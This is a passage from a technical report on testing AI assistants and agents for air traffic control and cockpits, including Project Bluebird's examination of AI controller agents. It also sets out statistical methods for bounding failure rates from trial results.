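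Only about three in every 1,000 approaches end in a go-around, which makes useful prediction difficult. Suppose a tool correctly predicts two of the three and gives a false warning on 1% of the other approaches. In 1,000 approaches, the controller receives two correct warnings and about ten false ones. If the controller acts on every warning, about ten departures are delayed unnecessarily, and the tool has no benefit if the controller learns to ignore it.

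The rarity of go-arounds also distorts the trials. At an airport with 20 arrivals an hour, a go-around would occur about once in 17 hours, so researchers have to add them to the exercise. The controller then sees a far higher ratio of correct to false warnings than the tool would give in service, and may trust it too much.

Other teams have studied go-arounds from the cockpit. HARVIS, an earlier assistant that some of FOCUS's developers worked on, suggests a go-around when an approach departs from limits based on expert pilots' knowledge. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) ran exercises with airline pilots in a Munich research simulator using SafeTeam's stabilised-approach assistant, which regulators had questioned.

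HARVIS had a proper comparison condition, as did some other cockpit trials:

| Assistant | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARVIS, go-around advice | 7 pilots, A320 simulator | Approaches with and without it | More accurate and timely decisions; no significant fall in workload |
| AdaptiveCoPilot, which adjusts guidance to brain activity | 8 pilots, virtual-reality cockpit | Ordinary guidance, and guidance adjusted at random | Faster task completion; more time in a good mental state for the task |
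| AIR-DA, help with clearances, decisions and landing preparation | 21 pilots, cockpit simulator | Each of three situations with and without it | Analysis under way when the trial was announced |

The first two rows come from Causse and colleagues' review, and the third from CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, which describes a trial in September and October 2025. The random condition in the AdaptiveCoPilot trial is worth copying. Pilots may perform differently just because a display keeps changing, or because they know researchers are testing something new. If pilots perform better with the assistant than with random changes, the timing of its changes must contribute something.

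### CODA: predicting a controller's mental state

CODA, a European project that began in 2023, tried to predict when en route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, would need help. The system predicts the controller's upcoming tasks from the traffic, and a psychological model turns those tasks into predictions of workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. A headset measures the controller's brain activity, and another sensor measures skin conductance. When CODA predicts a problem, it proposes that an AI take over some of the flights.

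CODA uses rules to choose among three modes, based on the traffic, the task load and the controller's mental state. In the lowest mode, the system only monitors and informs. In the middle mode, it needs the controller's approval for each transfer. In the highest mode, it transfers selected flights automatically, and the controller can take them back. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) limit these transfers to non-critical work and leave the controller to keep aircraft apart.

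The final trial took place in Madrid in March 2025, after CODA's *Validation Exercise 2* (2025) tested the mental-state predictions with controllers. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports that four controllers handled simulated traffic and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots. Traffic built up steadily in one scenario, eased gradually in another, and peaked suddenly twice in the third, with calmer periods between the peaks. The team combined the sensor data, questionnaires and simulator records into an index of how well the human and the AI worked together.

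Predictions of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. During the trial, vigilance and situational awareness improved, stress and fatigue fell, and there were fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. The controllers' mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the effort of learning the system and the need to keep watching the flights the AI had taken. The trial found no measurable effect on the number of aircraft handled.

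Other accounts of CODA are more favourable. CODA's announcement of its final results lists workload among the improvements, and Causse and colleagues write that the simulations demonstrated that such automation can balance workload effectively. The announcement also covers a workshop and an earlier simulation, which might explain part of the difference. But reducing workload was a main reason for building the system, and the four controllers in the final trial did not clearly experience a reduction. Veyrié and colleagues, who worked on CODA, call the trial results preliminary and do not claim a demonstrated gain in capacity.

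Bonelli also describes the combined index as a strong indicator of collaboration between the controller and the AI. To establish that, the team would need to compare the index with an independent measure of good collaboration, such as ratings by experienced supervisors who had not seen the index. Four controllers would be too few for a convincing comparison.

### What the trials are good at

Even small simulator trials are good at exposing design faults. A trial with five pilots was enough to show that FOCUS's boxes could stay on when they should disappear. But a trial of this size can't show that a fault is rare, because a sixth pilot might meet a problem that the first five did not.

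Simulator trials also test whether an assistant reduces workload, as designers often expect. Neither HARVIS nor CODA reduced it significantly. The effect can depend on the situation. FETA, another eye-tracking assistant, speaks a reminder such as "check speed" when a pilot neglects an instrument. Causse and colleagues report that in a trial with five pilots in an A320 simulator, FETA slightly increased workload and speed errors on easy landings but tended to improve heading accuracy on harder ones. A developer could respond by making the reminders less frequent when the landing is going well.

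Finally, trials reveal behaviour that a questionnaire written in advance would probably not ask about, such as forgetting that the wristband was vibrating.

### Few volunteers

The published trial of FOCUS had five participants, the published trial of COMBI had six, and the final trial of CODA had four. In a group of five, one person who scores 5 points higher on a ten-point scale raises the average by one point. Volunteers may also be unusually interested in new technology, and controllers who dislike the idea of an AI assistant are less likely to spend a day trying one.

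Researchers can collect more data from each participant by testing them repeatedly. Chen (2026) had 26 pilots each fly eight scenarios in a motion simulator, for a total of 208 flights with different degrees of startle and surprise. The analysis accounted for differences between individuals and between scenarios. Repeated flights make each pilot's result more dependable but do not make the group more varied, and pilots become harder to startle as the day goes on.

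Researchers can reach ordinary pilots through recurrent training, since airline crews have to return to the simulator regularly. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* describes a trial of a startle-recovery technique with 40 KLM pilots during such training. A trial of an AI assistant would need more preparation than a trial of a technique that pilots can learn in a classroom, and the airline would have to protect training time. But the researchers would be studying pilots who had not volunteered out of enthusiasm for AI.

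### Emergencies that people expect

Participants usually know that something will go wrong. The FOCUS team did not tell pilots about the lightning strike or the cargo shift, but the pilots knew the aim of the study, had practised with the assistant and were wearing sensors. Pilots who expect a problem are likely to react faster and more calmly than they would on an ordinary flight, which could make the assistant look either more effective or less necessary than it is.

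A scenario can also leave out complications that a real failure would bring. Before the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, for instance, Boeing's simulator tests omitted the alerts that accompanied the real failure. Duchevet and colleagues note that startle and surprise are difficult to cause in simulators, and cite earlier advice to use the most realistic simulators available.

One remedy is to hide the event in a session that appears to have another purpose. Pilots could agree to a study of "cockpit displays in normal and abnormal operations", fly three uneventful approaches, and encounter the lightning strike on the fourth. Some participants should have no emergency, so that pilots don't hear from earlier participants that every session includes one. An ethics committee would have to approve the partial disclosure, and the researchers would explain the real purpose afterwards.

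AI assistants can also be tested in real flights, which add motion, weather and real consequences. In May 2025, four test pilots flew a light aircraft with DARWIN, a digital co-pilot, near Gorizia in Italy, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. But the emergencies were simulated, and test pilots are among the people least likely to be caught unprepared.

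### Short exposure

FOCUS's pilots had about 20 minutes to get used to the assistant. The simulator used for CODA also limited the length of each scenario, according to CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025), and its interface differed from those of real control rooms. Short exposure can make an assistant look worse than it is because people are still learning to use it. This may partly explain why CODA did not reduce workload.

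Novelty can make an assistant look better in a trial, because people tend to check a new tool's suggestions carefully. A one-day trial can't detect the complacency or loss of skill that may follow months of good advice, however many people take part.

The months-long simulations Kirwan proposes would address this directly. For ISA, controllers might work one simulated shift a week with the tool for half a year. At intervals, the researchers would switch it off without warning and compare the controllers' performance with that of colleagues who had spent the same time in the simulator without ISA. The second group is necessary because half a year of extra practice could improve anyone's performance. Such a study would be expensive, and towers are often short of staff, so a project might reserve it for a design that has already passed shorter trials.

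### Assistants that seldom fail

In most trials the assistant works as intended. In the first FOCUS evaluation, a person stood in for the startle detector, so the trial could not show how pilots would respond to a real detector's false alarms or missed detections. The team learned more about failure from the accidental eye-tracker fault than from anything in the plan. For COMBI, it would be useful to plan a failure in which the safety bar shows 100% for a route to an airport whose runway is too short. Kirwan argues that crews need to see the AI fail or become unavailable in realistic simulations so that they can learn to recover.

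Planned failures have to be rare enough to be believable. If ISA displays an unsafe order once in 1,000 changes and a session contains 50 changes, researchers would wait an average of 20 sessions for a natural error. Planting one in each session would make errors 20 times as frequent as in service, and controllers who had caught one would look for the next. Their detection rate would then be too high to use in a safety case.

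The most realistic observation is therefore how each controller responds to the first unexpected error. Each controller provides only one such observation, so a trial with four controllers yields only four, which makes the shortage of volunteers worse. A project could combine the remedies by dividing 40 controllers, for example, into two equal groups, one meeting its first wrong order in the second week and the other after six months. If one controller in 20 missed the early error and eight in 20 missed the late one, the developers would have strong evidence that long use weakens checking.

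## Testing AI controllers with the human examination

Trainee controllers at NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, must pass a practical examination in a simulator before starting advanced training. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, gives a version of that examination to AI agents. These agents control a sector of simulated airspace alone, whereas ISA only advises a controller. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) places the agents between EASA's levels 2 and 3. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) presents the examination framework, called Machine Basic Training, and its first results.

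### From trainee course to machine test

NATS's Area Basic course lasts five months. Trainees study subjects such as aviation law, weather and aircraft performance, and work through about 30 simulator exercises with an instructor. They control a fictional sector called Medway, speak to a person who plays the pilots, and make notes on paper strips. Instructors mark them on six competencies:

- **Safety:** keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, by methods that would still work if the controller gave no further instructions.
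- **Controlling:** using turns, climbs and descents effectively.
- **Planning:** anticipating traffic and preparing for it.
- **Coordination:** agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary, and keeping to the agreement.
- **Communication:** speaking clearly and correctly on the radio.
- **Human factors:** attitude to training, and resilience after mistakes.

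The course implements UK regulations on controller training. An internal NATS document links each legal requirement to a teaching and assessment method, and 39 of its objectives, such as "Identify separation problems", require a practical assessment. The Bluebird team held 15 workshops with working controllers and instructors to decide which objectives should apply to a machine. They kept most of the first four competencies and left out human factors and nearly all of communication. The agents send instructions through a software interface, the simulator fills in the strips, and the levels at which aircraft leave the sector are set in advance.

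### The simulated airspace

The examination runs inside Bluebird's digital twin, a computer model of real airspace that draws on operational data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the 32 sectors that the London Area Control Centre manages, built with records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The twin can replay a past day while an agent controls one sector. Aircraft in that sector respond to the agent, and all the others follow their recorded paths.

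Real aircraft of the same type climb and descend differently, partly because their weights and their airlines' procedures differ. The twin reproduces this variation by adding learned corrections to BADA, EUROCONTROL's standard model of aircraft performance. For a descending aircraft, the drag at altitude *h* is

*D(h) = average drag at h + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …*

Each φ is a typical way that drag departs from the average as altitude changes, and each α is a random weight that sets how much of it to add. The twin draws new weights for each aircraft from a distribution fitted to past flights, so two Boeing 737s given the same instruction will descend along different paths. With average weights, the model's error in predicting a 737-800's rate of descent was 44% lower than BADA's but still averaged 566 feet per minute.

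The Medway exercises run on a copy of the training college's own flight model, which doesn't have this random variation. Carvell and colleagues checked the copy by giving it the instructions from 46 trainee runs of three examination exercises. Depending on the exercise, 92% to 100% of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their original paths. Instructors had advised that differences smaller than this were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict, and the team checked the remaining aircraft by hand. Keane and colleagues are writing an assurance case for the whole twin but don't yet claim to have shown that it is accurate enough for its intended use.

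### The 2025 examinations

Two agents took the examination. Hawk follows rules that its developers derived from interviews with experts and training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. Falcon treats the task as an optimisation problem. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and levels, and repeatedly adjusts them to find a safe and efficient way through the sector.

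Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises that the college keeps hidden from candidates. An instructor watched each run, wrote a report and graded each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate certified assessor then read the reports and gave an overall verdict on each competency. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor usually overlooks a small, isolated error but may fail a candidate for a repeated flaw.

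Both agents took the examination in January 2025, and Hawk took it again in August after its developers had revised it.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

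Neither agent passed. In January, Hawk failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit level. Its developers then gave exit levels higher priority and made Hawk check for conflicts earlier, and in August every aircraft left at the right level. Falcon did well in coordination from the start because its developers had made the exit conditions a fixed constraint. It scored lower than Hawk in controlling because it tended to use highly optimised paths rather than the orderly, repeatable methods that the college teaches.

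Because these verdicts depend on human judgement, Carvell and colleagues also tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. This is well above chance, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. Still, a different instructor could easily have given a run a different grade. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three instructors' marks would have a reliability of about 0.81, so it would be worth having three instructors mark each run when a verdict is close.

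### Faults that a simple count would miss

The assessor judged safety unsatisfactory every time, although neither agent let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation. An automatic count of lost separations, the most obvious measure of safety, would have given both agents a perfect score. The comments on Hawk list one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, and those on Falcon mention several situations in which safety "was not ensured".

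To ensure separation, a controller has to choose instructions that remain safe if the aircraft don't behave as predicted. Suppose one aircraft is climbing through the level of another, and the controller expects them to pass 6 nautical miles apart. That meets the minimum, but a slow climb or a change in the wind could bring them closer. A careful controller would first clear the climbing aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below the other, and let it continue once they had passed. In an exercise without random variation, the riskier method of letting it climb straight through usually works, so the danger can't be detected by counting lost separations.

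The instructors also explained what had gone wrong. When Hawk missed one exit level by a wide margin, for example, they noted that it had not tried having the aircraft circle to lose height. An automatic check would have recorded the missed level but not what a trained controller would have tried.

Developers can automate some of this judgement. Keane and colleagues describe a measure called "technical safety", which checks whether aircraft would stay apart without further instructions, allowing for uncertainty in their predicted paths. Comparing its results with instructors' safety marks for the same runs would be a useful next step.

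### How independent the examination is

HAIKU's design teams took part in the hazard analyses that supplied many of their scenarios. NATS's training specialists wrote the Medway exercises for human trainees before Hawk and Falcon existed, so they could not have tailored the exercises to these agents. Carvell and colleagues argue that academic researchers have often simplified air traffic control to fit their preferred technology, which makes good results hard to apply to real operations.

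The examination is only partly independent, however. The exercises were fixed in advance, but the Bluebird team chose which objectives to apply. One aim of the workshops was to remove objectives that complicated the engineering without being part of the core task. The team can also switch off the wind for an agent that can't handle it. There is no fixed pass mark, so the standard depends on the judgement of instructors, who know they are watching a machine and work for one of the project's partners.

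Hawk's developers may also have known the exercises before the August retest. They had received detailed reports on its January runs, and the study mentions only three examination exercises, which suggests that Hawk faced the same ones both times. The developers made general changes to Hawk's rules, but some of the improvement may apply only to those exercises. According to Keane and colleagues, the college has 12 versions of the examination, so future retests could use new ones.

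### What a pass would show

A human trainee who passes this examination moves on to advanced training, and must then complete more training before receiving a licence. Even for a human, therefore, a pass does not show competence to control real traffic.

The examination also relies on abilities that almost every human candidate has. An instructor who sees a trainee separate two crossing aircraft can reasonably assume that the trainee could do it again if one of them arrived a minute later. The instructor can also expect the trainee to notice when something makes no sense and ask for help. An AI agent could give the same instructions without any of these abilities, so a pass would be weaker evidence of what it will do next.

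Several of the objectives the team left out concern such abilities. The agents don't have to check that pilots repeat instructions correctly, confirm the identity of arriving aircraft, or resolve a conflict by talking to a neighbouring sector. A case for using an agent in service would need separate evidence that it, or someone working with it, can do these things.

An agent might also fail when an exercise changes slightly. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that a rules-based agent from Bluebird generally relies on standard manoeuvres being safe in familiar arrangements of aircraft. A rule to turn one aircraft behind another might work at normal speeds but leave too little room if a strong tailwind sped up the turning aircraft. The rules-based agent also simulates a short time ahead, which may catch some of these errors. Falcon works out new paths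 for each situation, so it may cope better with unfamiliar arrangements, but only if it predicts the aircraft's movements well enough.

Tests of language models provide more direct evidence that a small change in conditions can matter. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a transcript of a light aircraft's tour of the San Francisco Bay area. Each model replied to 36 radio calls in turn. The researchers kept the model's own earlier replies in the conversation in one condition and replaced them with the real controller's in the other.

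With the most detailed set of instructions, the models' errors built up over the conversation, and replacing their earlier replies with correct ones largely solved this. In one example, a model working from its own replies answered "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and given the pilot a new frequency. With the correct history, it handled the same call properly. A model that does well on single exchanges may therefore fail over a whole flight.

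Ghazanfari and colleagues also found that the models reliably imitated the form of controllers' speech but fell short on its operational content. Fluent, correct phrases are some evidence that a human trainee understands the traffic, but they were much weaker evidence of understanding in these models. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

Carvell and colleagues present the examination as a realistic way to measure progress on the fundamentals of the job. The Bluebird researchers do not claim that a pass would show an agent to be ready for service, and Pepper and colleagues state that deployment would need substantial further validation and regulatory work. For routine traffic, however, Pepper and colleagues write that current agents are already close to human controllers' performance. The examination results only partly support this, because safety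 is the one competency Hawk still fails, and the standard is that of a trainee's first simulator examinations.

### Varying the exercises

Keane and colleagues propose testing an agent on far more than three exercises. It should face all 12 versions of the examination, real traffic samples from different sectors, dates and times, and unusual events such as storms. It should never lose separation between aircraft, and it should match experienced controllers on the other measures.

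Randomised variants of each exercise would test directly whether an agent can cope with small changes. The twin can already generate scenarios with different traffic densities, conflicts and weather, and reproduce any of them exactly from a stored random seed. A tester could make 100 variants of one examination exercise by shifting each aircraft's arrival by up to 30 seconds and slightly changing its rate of climb. Most of the intended conflicts should remain, so an agent that understands the problem should do about as well as before. If an agent fails in a cluster of similar variants, its developers can look for the cause in what those variants have in common.

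This would produce 50 hours of traffic, too much for instructors to watch after every change to an agent. The twin can run a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so the simulation itself would take about an hour if the agent could keep up. Instructors could use the technical safety measure to pick out suspicious runs to review, and should also watch a random sample of the others to find faults that the measure misses.

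In 2024, researchers used a similar method to test language models with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. When they changed only the numbers in the problems, every model's accuracy fell. They would have missed this fall if they had used only the original problems. Models have improved greatly since then.

Human trainees should attempt some of the variants too, because they may also do worse on unfamiliar versions. Without their results, nobody can tell whether an agent's performance drops unusually far. The technology is already suitable for testing people. NATS (2026) reports using a platform based on its digital twin research to assess candidates for controller training in autumn 2025.

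Testers could also run the exercises with the twin's random model of aircraft performance, which Carvell and colleagues plan to use in future scenarios. Some of the risky clearances that instructors criticised would then lead to actual losses of separation, which software can count. Emergencies are harder to vary automatically. Keane and colleagues use language models to create traffic scenarios from written requests, but according to Pepper and colleagues, someone still has to set up events such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand.

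Outside researchers can run some tests themselves, since Project Bluebird's *Bluebird Gymnasium* provides open-source software with five artificial sectors. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the project has also had an agent control recorded traffic in one sector over London, while human controllers handled the sector above and commented on the agent's performance. The project planned a 2026 trial with live data, in which the agent would instruct only digital copies of the aircraft.

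### AIRHILT and the shortage of failures

The tasks that Bluebird left out include correcting a pilot who repeats an instruction wrongly. That task is central to *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025), an open test bed from the Georgia Institute of Technology for assistants that warn pilots or controllers of conflicts. These assistants combine radio speech, camera images and the positions that aircraft broadcast. Other researchers can connect their own speech recognition, image detection or decision software and run it on the same scenarios.

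Garib and colleagues wrote the scenarios because dangerous events are rare, and even rarer in public datasets. The events in which speech recognition would help most depend heavily on circumstances, such as the airport's layout, the amount of traffic and how tired people are. A recording from one airport may therefore be of little use at another. Simulated failures can make up for the shortage, but Garib and colleagues acknowledge that these may differ from real ones.

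Three of AIRHILT's six families of scenarios take place at an airport and involve aircraft, vehicles or animals on the runway. The other three take place in the air and involve converging aircraft, emergencies, and intruders that do not broadcast their position. In one runway scenario, the tower clears an aircraft to land on runway 01. The pilot reads back "runway 19", the controller replies "roger", and the tower later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01. Testers can vary the radio noise, visibility and timing, and reproduce each variant exactly.

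So far, Garib and colleagues have published results only for conflicts between aircraft on the runway, with ten runs of each type. Their demonstration assistant gave its first warning an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. An airliner landing at 140 knots covers about 550 metres in that time. Whether that is soon enough depends on how far apart the aircraft were when the conflict began, which the average does not show. Speech recognition took about 5.9 seconds, so it is the obvious part to speed up. They have not published the rates of missed conflicts or false alarms, and no pilots or controllers have taken part in a controlled study.

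AIRHILT also lacks the independence that makes the NATS examination attractive. The same team wrote the scenarios, built the demonstration assistant and adjusted its warning thresholds by experiment. There is no established standard for how fast or accurate such an assistant must be. Controllers and instructors could agree on how late a warning can come in each scenario and still be useful, and write further scenarios that the developers don't see before the test.

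## What passed cases say about failure rates

An assistant that passes all its trials may still fail in service. How low a failure rate the passes can support depends on the number of trials, how the testers chose them, and what was known about the system beforehand. The calculation is simplest when the assistant has failed no trials, and it shows why a few simulator sessions can't support a claim of high reliability.

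### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each time ISA changes the runway order, it has the same unknown probability *p* of displaying an unsafe one. If the trials are independent, the probability that ISA passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

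For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Five passes are therefore compatible with an assistant that fails about 45% of the time. The five trials are only an illustration, since no HAIKU prototype has a measured record of five successes in five randomly drawn situations. The 45% is not an estimate of how often any of the prototypes fails.

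The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. To support a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours, a system would have to run for about three billion hours without failing. A thousand simulators running day and night would need more than 340 years to do this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this limit as the usual requirement for catastrophic failures in civil transport aircraft. Even a system that just met it would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

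Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the "95%" means a clean record would have at most a 5% chance of occurring if the failure rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To work out that chance, an assessor must also judge how plausible different failure rates were before the trials.

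One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers would need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work showing that, after a fix, keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count from zero. A fix can also introduce a new fault, in which case the earlier passes are weak evidence about the repaired system.

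The trials also have to be independent. A simulator session with 50 changes of order has one controller, one wind and one pattern of traffic, so a controller who overlooks the first change may well overlook the next few. In the worst case, the 50 changes provide little more evidence than one trial. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Salako and Zhao, who found that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the result.

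### Why hand-picked scenarios break the calculation

The bound applies to service only if the testers draw their trials at random from the operational profile, which describes the situations the system will meet and how often each occurs. The hazard-based scenarios for ISA were not drawn this way. If ISA passed all of them, that would be evidence that it handles those scenarios, but we could not use the formula to derive a failure rate for Alicante from the result.

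*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about self-driving cars. Developers can test a vast number of scenarios and reach 100% on some measure of coverage without knowing the remaining risk, because coverage measures which situations they have tested, not how often those situations arise.

Testing on difficult scenarios may not make the result cautious, because a system that copes with hard cases can still fail on easy ones. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software seldom has an identifiable scale of stress comparable to the load on a steel beam. ISA might order eight aircraft correctly in a storm but make a mistake on a quiet evening because one aircraft slows down in an unusual way.

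To calculate the overall failure probability, an assessor divides operations into classes of situation and adds up their contributions:

*p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ = Σ wᵢpᵢ*

Each *w* is the share of operations that falls in a class, and each *p* is the probability of failure within it. The figures below are invented for ISA:

| Class of situation | Share of order changes | Probability of an unsafe order | Contribution |
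|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000009 |
| Changing wind | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| Unannounced flying-school aircraft | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 100% | | about 0.00022 |

The rarest class accounts for about 91% of the risk. If the testers had left it out, they would have estimated the failure probability at about 2 in 100,000, when it is really about 22 in 100,000. Even millions of trials of the other two classes would not have corrected the error.

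Testers can choose the classes by hand and still estimate a failure rate, provided that they sample at random within each class and know the shares. In the formula, an untested class can add no more than its own share to the total, because its failure probability can't exceed 1. Before any tests, the flying-school class could add as much as 0.001. If ISA then passed 300 random trials from that class, the 95% limit on its contribution would fall to 0.1% of 1%, or 0.00001. Testers who sampled from all traffic would need about 300,000 trials to get 300 from that class.

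Those shares are often the least reliable numbers in the calculation. If the flying school doubles its activity, its contribution to the risk doubles, even though ISA has not changed. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list such changes in the operational profile as an unsolved problem for cars, where new roads and roadworks have the same effect.

Neither dividing trials equally among classes of situation nor sampling at random from real traffic is always better at finding faults. Suppose testers have 100 trials, ten classes, and a fault that appears in only one class. Equal division gives that class ten trials. If the class makes up 1% of real traffic, random sampling gives it about one trial, so equal division is more likely to reveal the fault. If it makes up half of real traffic, random sampling gives it about 50 trials and is more likely to reveal the fault. How often a fault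 causes errors also matters. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Finding and fixing such faults makes almost no difference to reliability in service.

Even a perfect random sample of simulated cases measures failure rates only in the simulator. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose checking a simulator by comparing its failure estimates with real ones. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). They calculate a probability of only about 83% that the two estimates differ by no more than two percentage points, so the simulator fails a test that requires 95%. The method works only when there are failures to compare. If ISA produced no unsafe orders in a few hundred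 changes in the tower and none in the simulator, the two records would match even if the simulator lacked the conditions that cause ISA to fail.

### Why testing alone can't show very high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for ways to avoid the enormous amount of testing needed to measure such software's reliability. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

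One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how a program improves as its developers fix faults. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose failure probability had fallen below one in 1,000 inputs after six fixes. On the fitted trend, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because the program would fail so rarely by then. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Early in testing, the total running time was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and later it was 70 times.

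Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could be shown to meet the target in about 16 months. They did not think this would help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs every second. It could help with one part of ISA, the landing-time model. If Alicante has 150 arrivals a day, a million simulated approaches represent about 18 years of traffic, and a computer could run the model on all of them quickly. Tests that involve the controller would still have to run in real time.

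Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that faster, cheaper computers made very long simulated tests practical, but noted that the main doubt is then about the test equipment. If the program that marks ISA's orders as safe or unsafe has a fault, a million passes may all share the same mistake.

Their 1993 paper also gives a rule of thumb for someone who starts with no opinion about a system. After a period without failure, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is 50%, so a thousand hours without failure gives a 50% chance of a thousand more. For an assessor to put the chance of a million failure-free hours at 50% after only a thousand hours of testing, they must have thought it almost that likely before the test began.

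A developer's good record is weaker evidence about its next product than one might expect. If each of its last *n* products proved reliable enough, and the assessor began with no opinion, the next one has a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being reliable enough too. After eight successes, that is 90%. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a developer's first AI assistant.

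AI assistants are not the only aviation software without a demonstrated failure rate. DO-178, the aviation industry's software guidance, set no numerical targets for software errors, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy enough results, and relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this insufficient, and in 2011 they noted that others had since used their own argument to defend it. The defence is weaker for machine learning because some established practices, such as tracing each requirement to a piece of code, don't carry over to a trained model.

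### Starting from prior evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them include that knowledge by expressing their beliefs about the failure rate as a "prior" probability distribution, then updating it with the test results. But a complete distribution assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. When the tests produce no failures, the unjustified detail can determine the conclusion.

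Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and a calculation finds the distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result. Suppose the assessor of ISA is 90% confident before the trials that it displays an unsafe order at most once in 100,000 changes (*ε*), and wants to be 95% confident that the probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000 (*p*). In the worst case, a good ISA fails exactly once in 100,000 changes, and a bad one fails only just more often than once in 1,000, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After *n* clean trials,

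*confidence = 0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]*

This reaches 95% confidence after about 750 trials, compared with about 3,000 for the zero-failure bound. If the assessor had started only 10% confident, it would take about 5,200 trials.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues developed this version of the method for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative one requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

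The method needs fewer trials because the assessor starts out confident. In the ISA example, 750 trials only reduce the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%, and something else has to justify the initial 90% confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. ISA currently has no such subsystem and no family of similar tools with a long record, so its assessor would have trouble defending 90%. The method at least makes that weakness visible. It also can't support any claim stronger than the original belief. If the assessor's only prior belief concerns a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, no number of passed trials can justify concluding that ISA is better than that.

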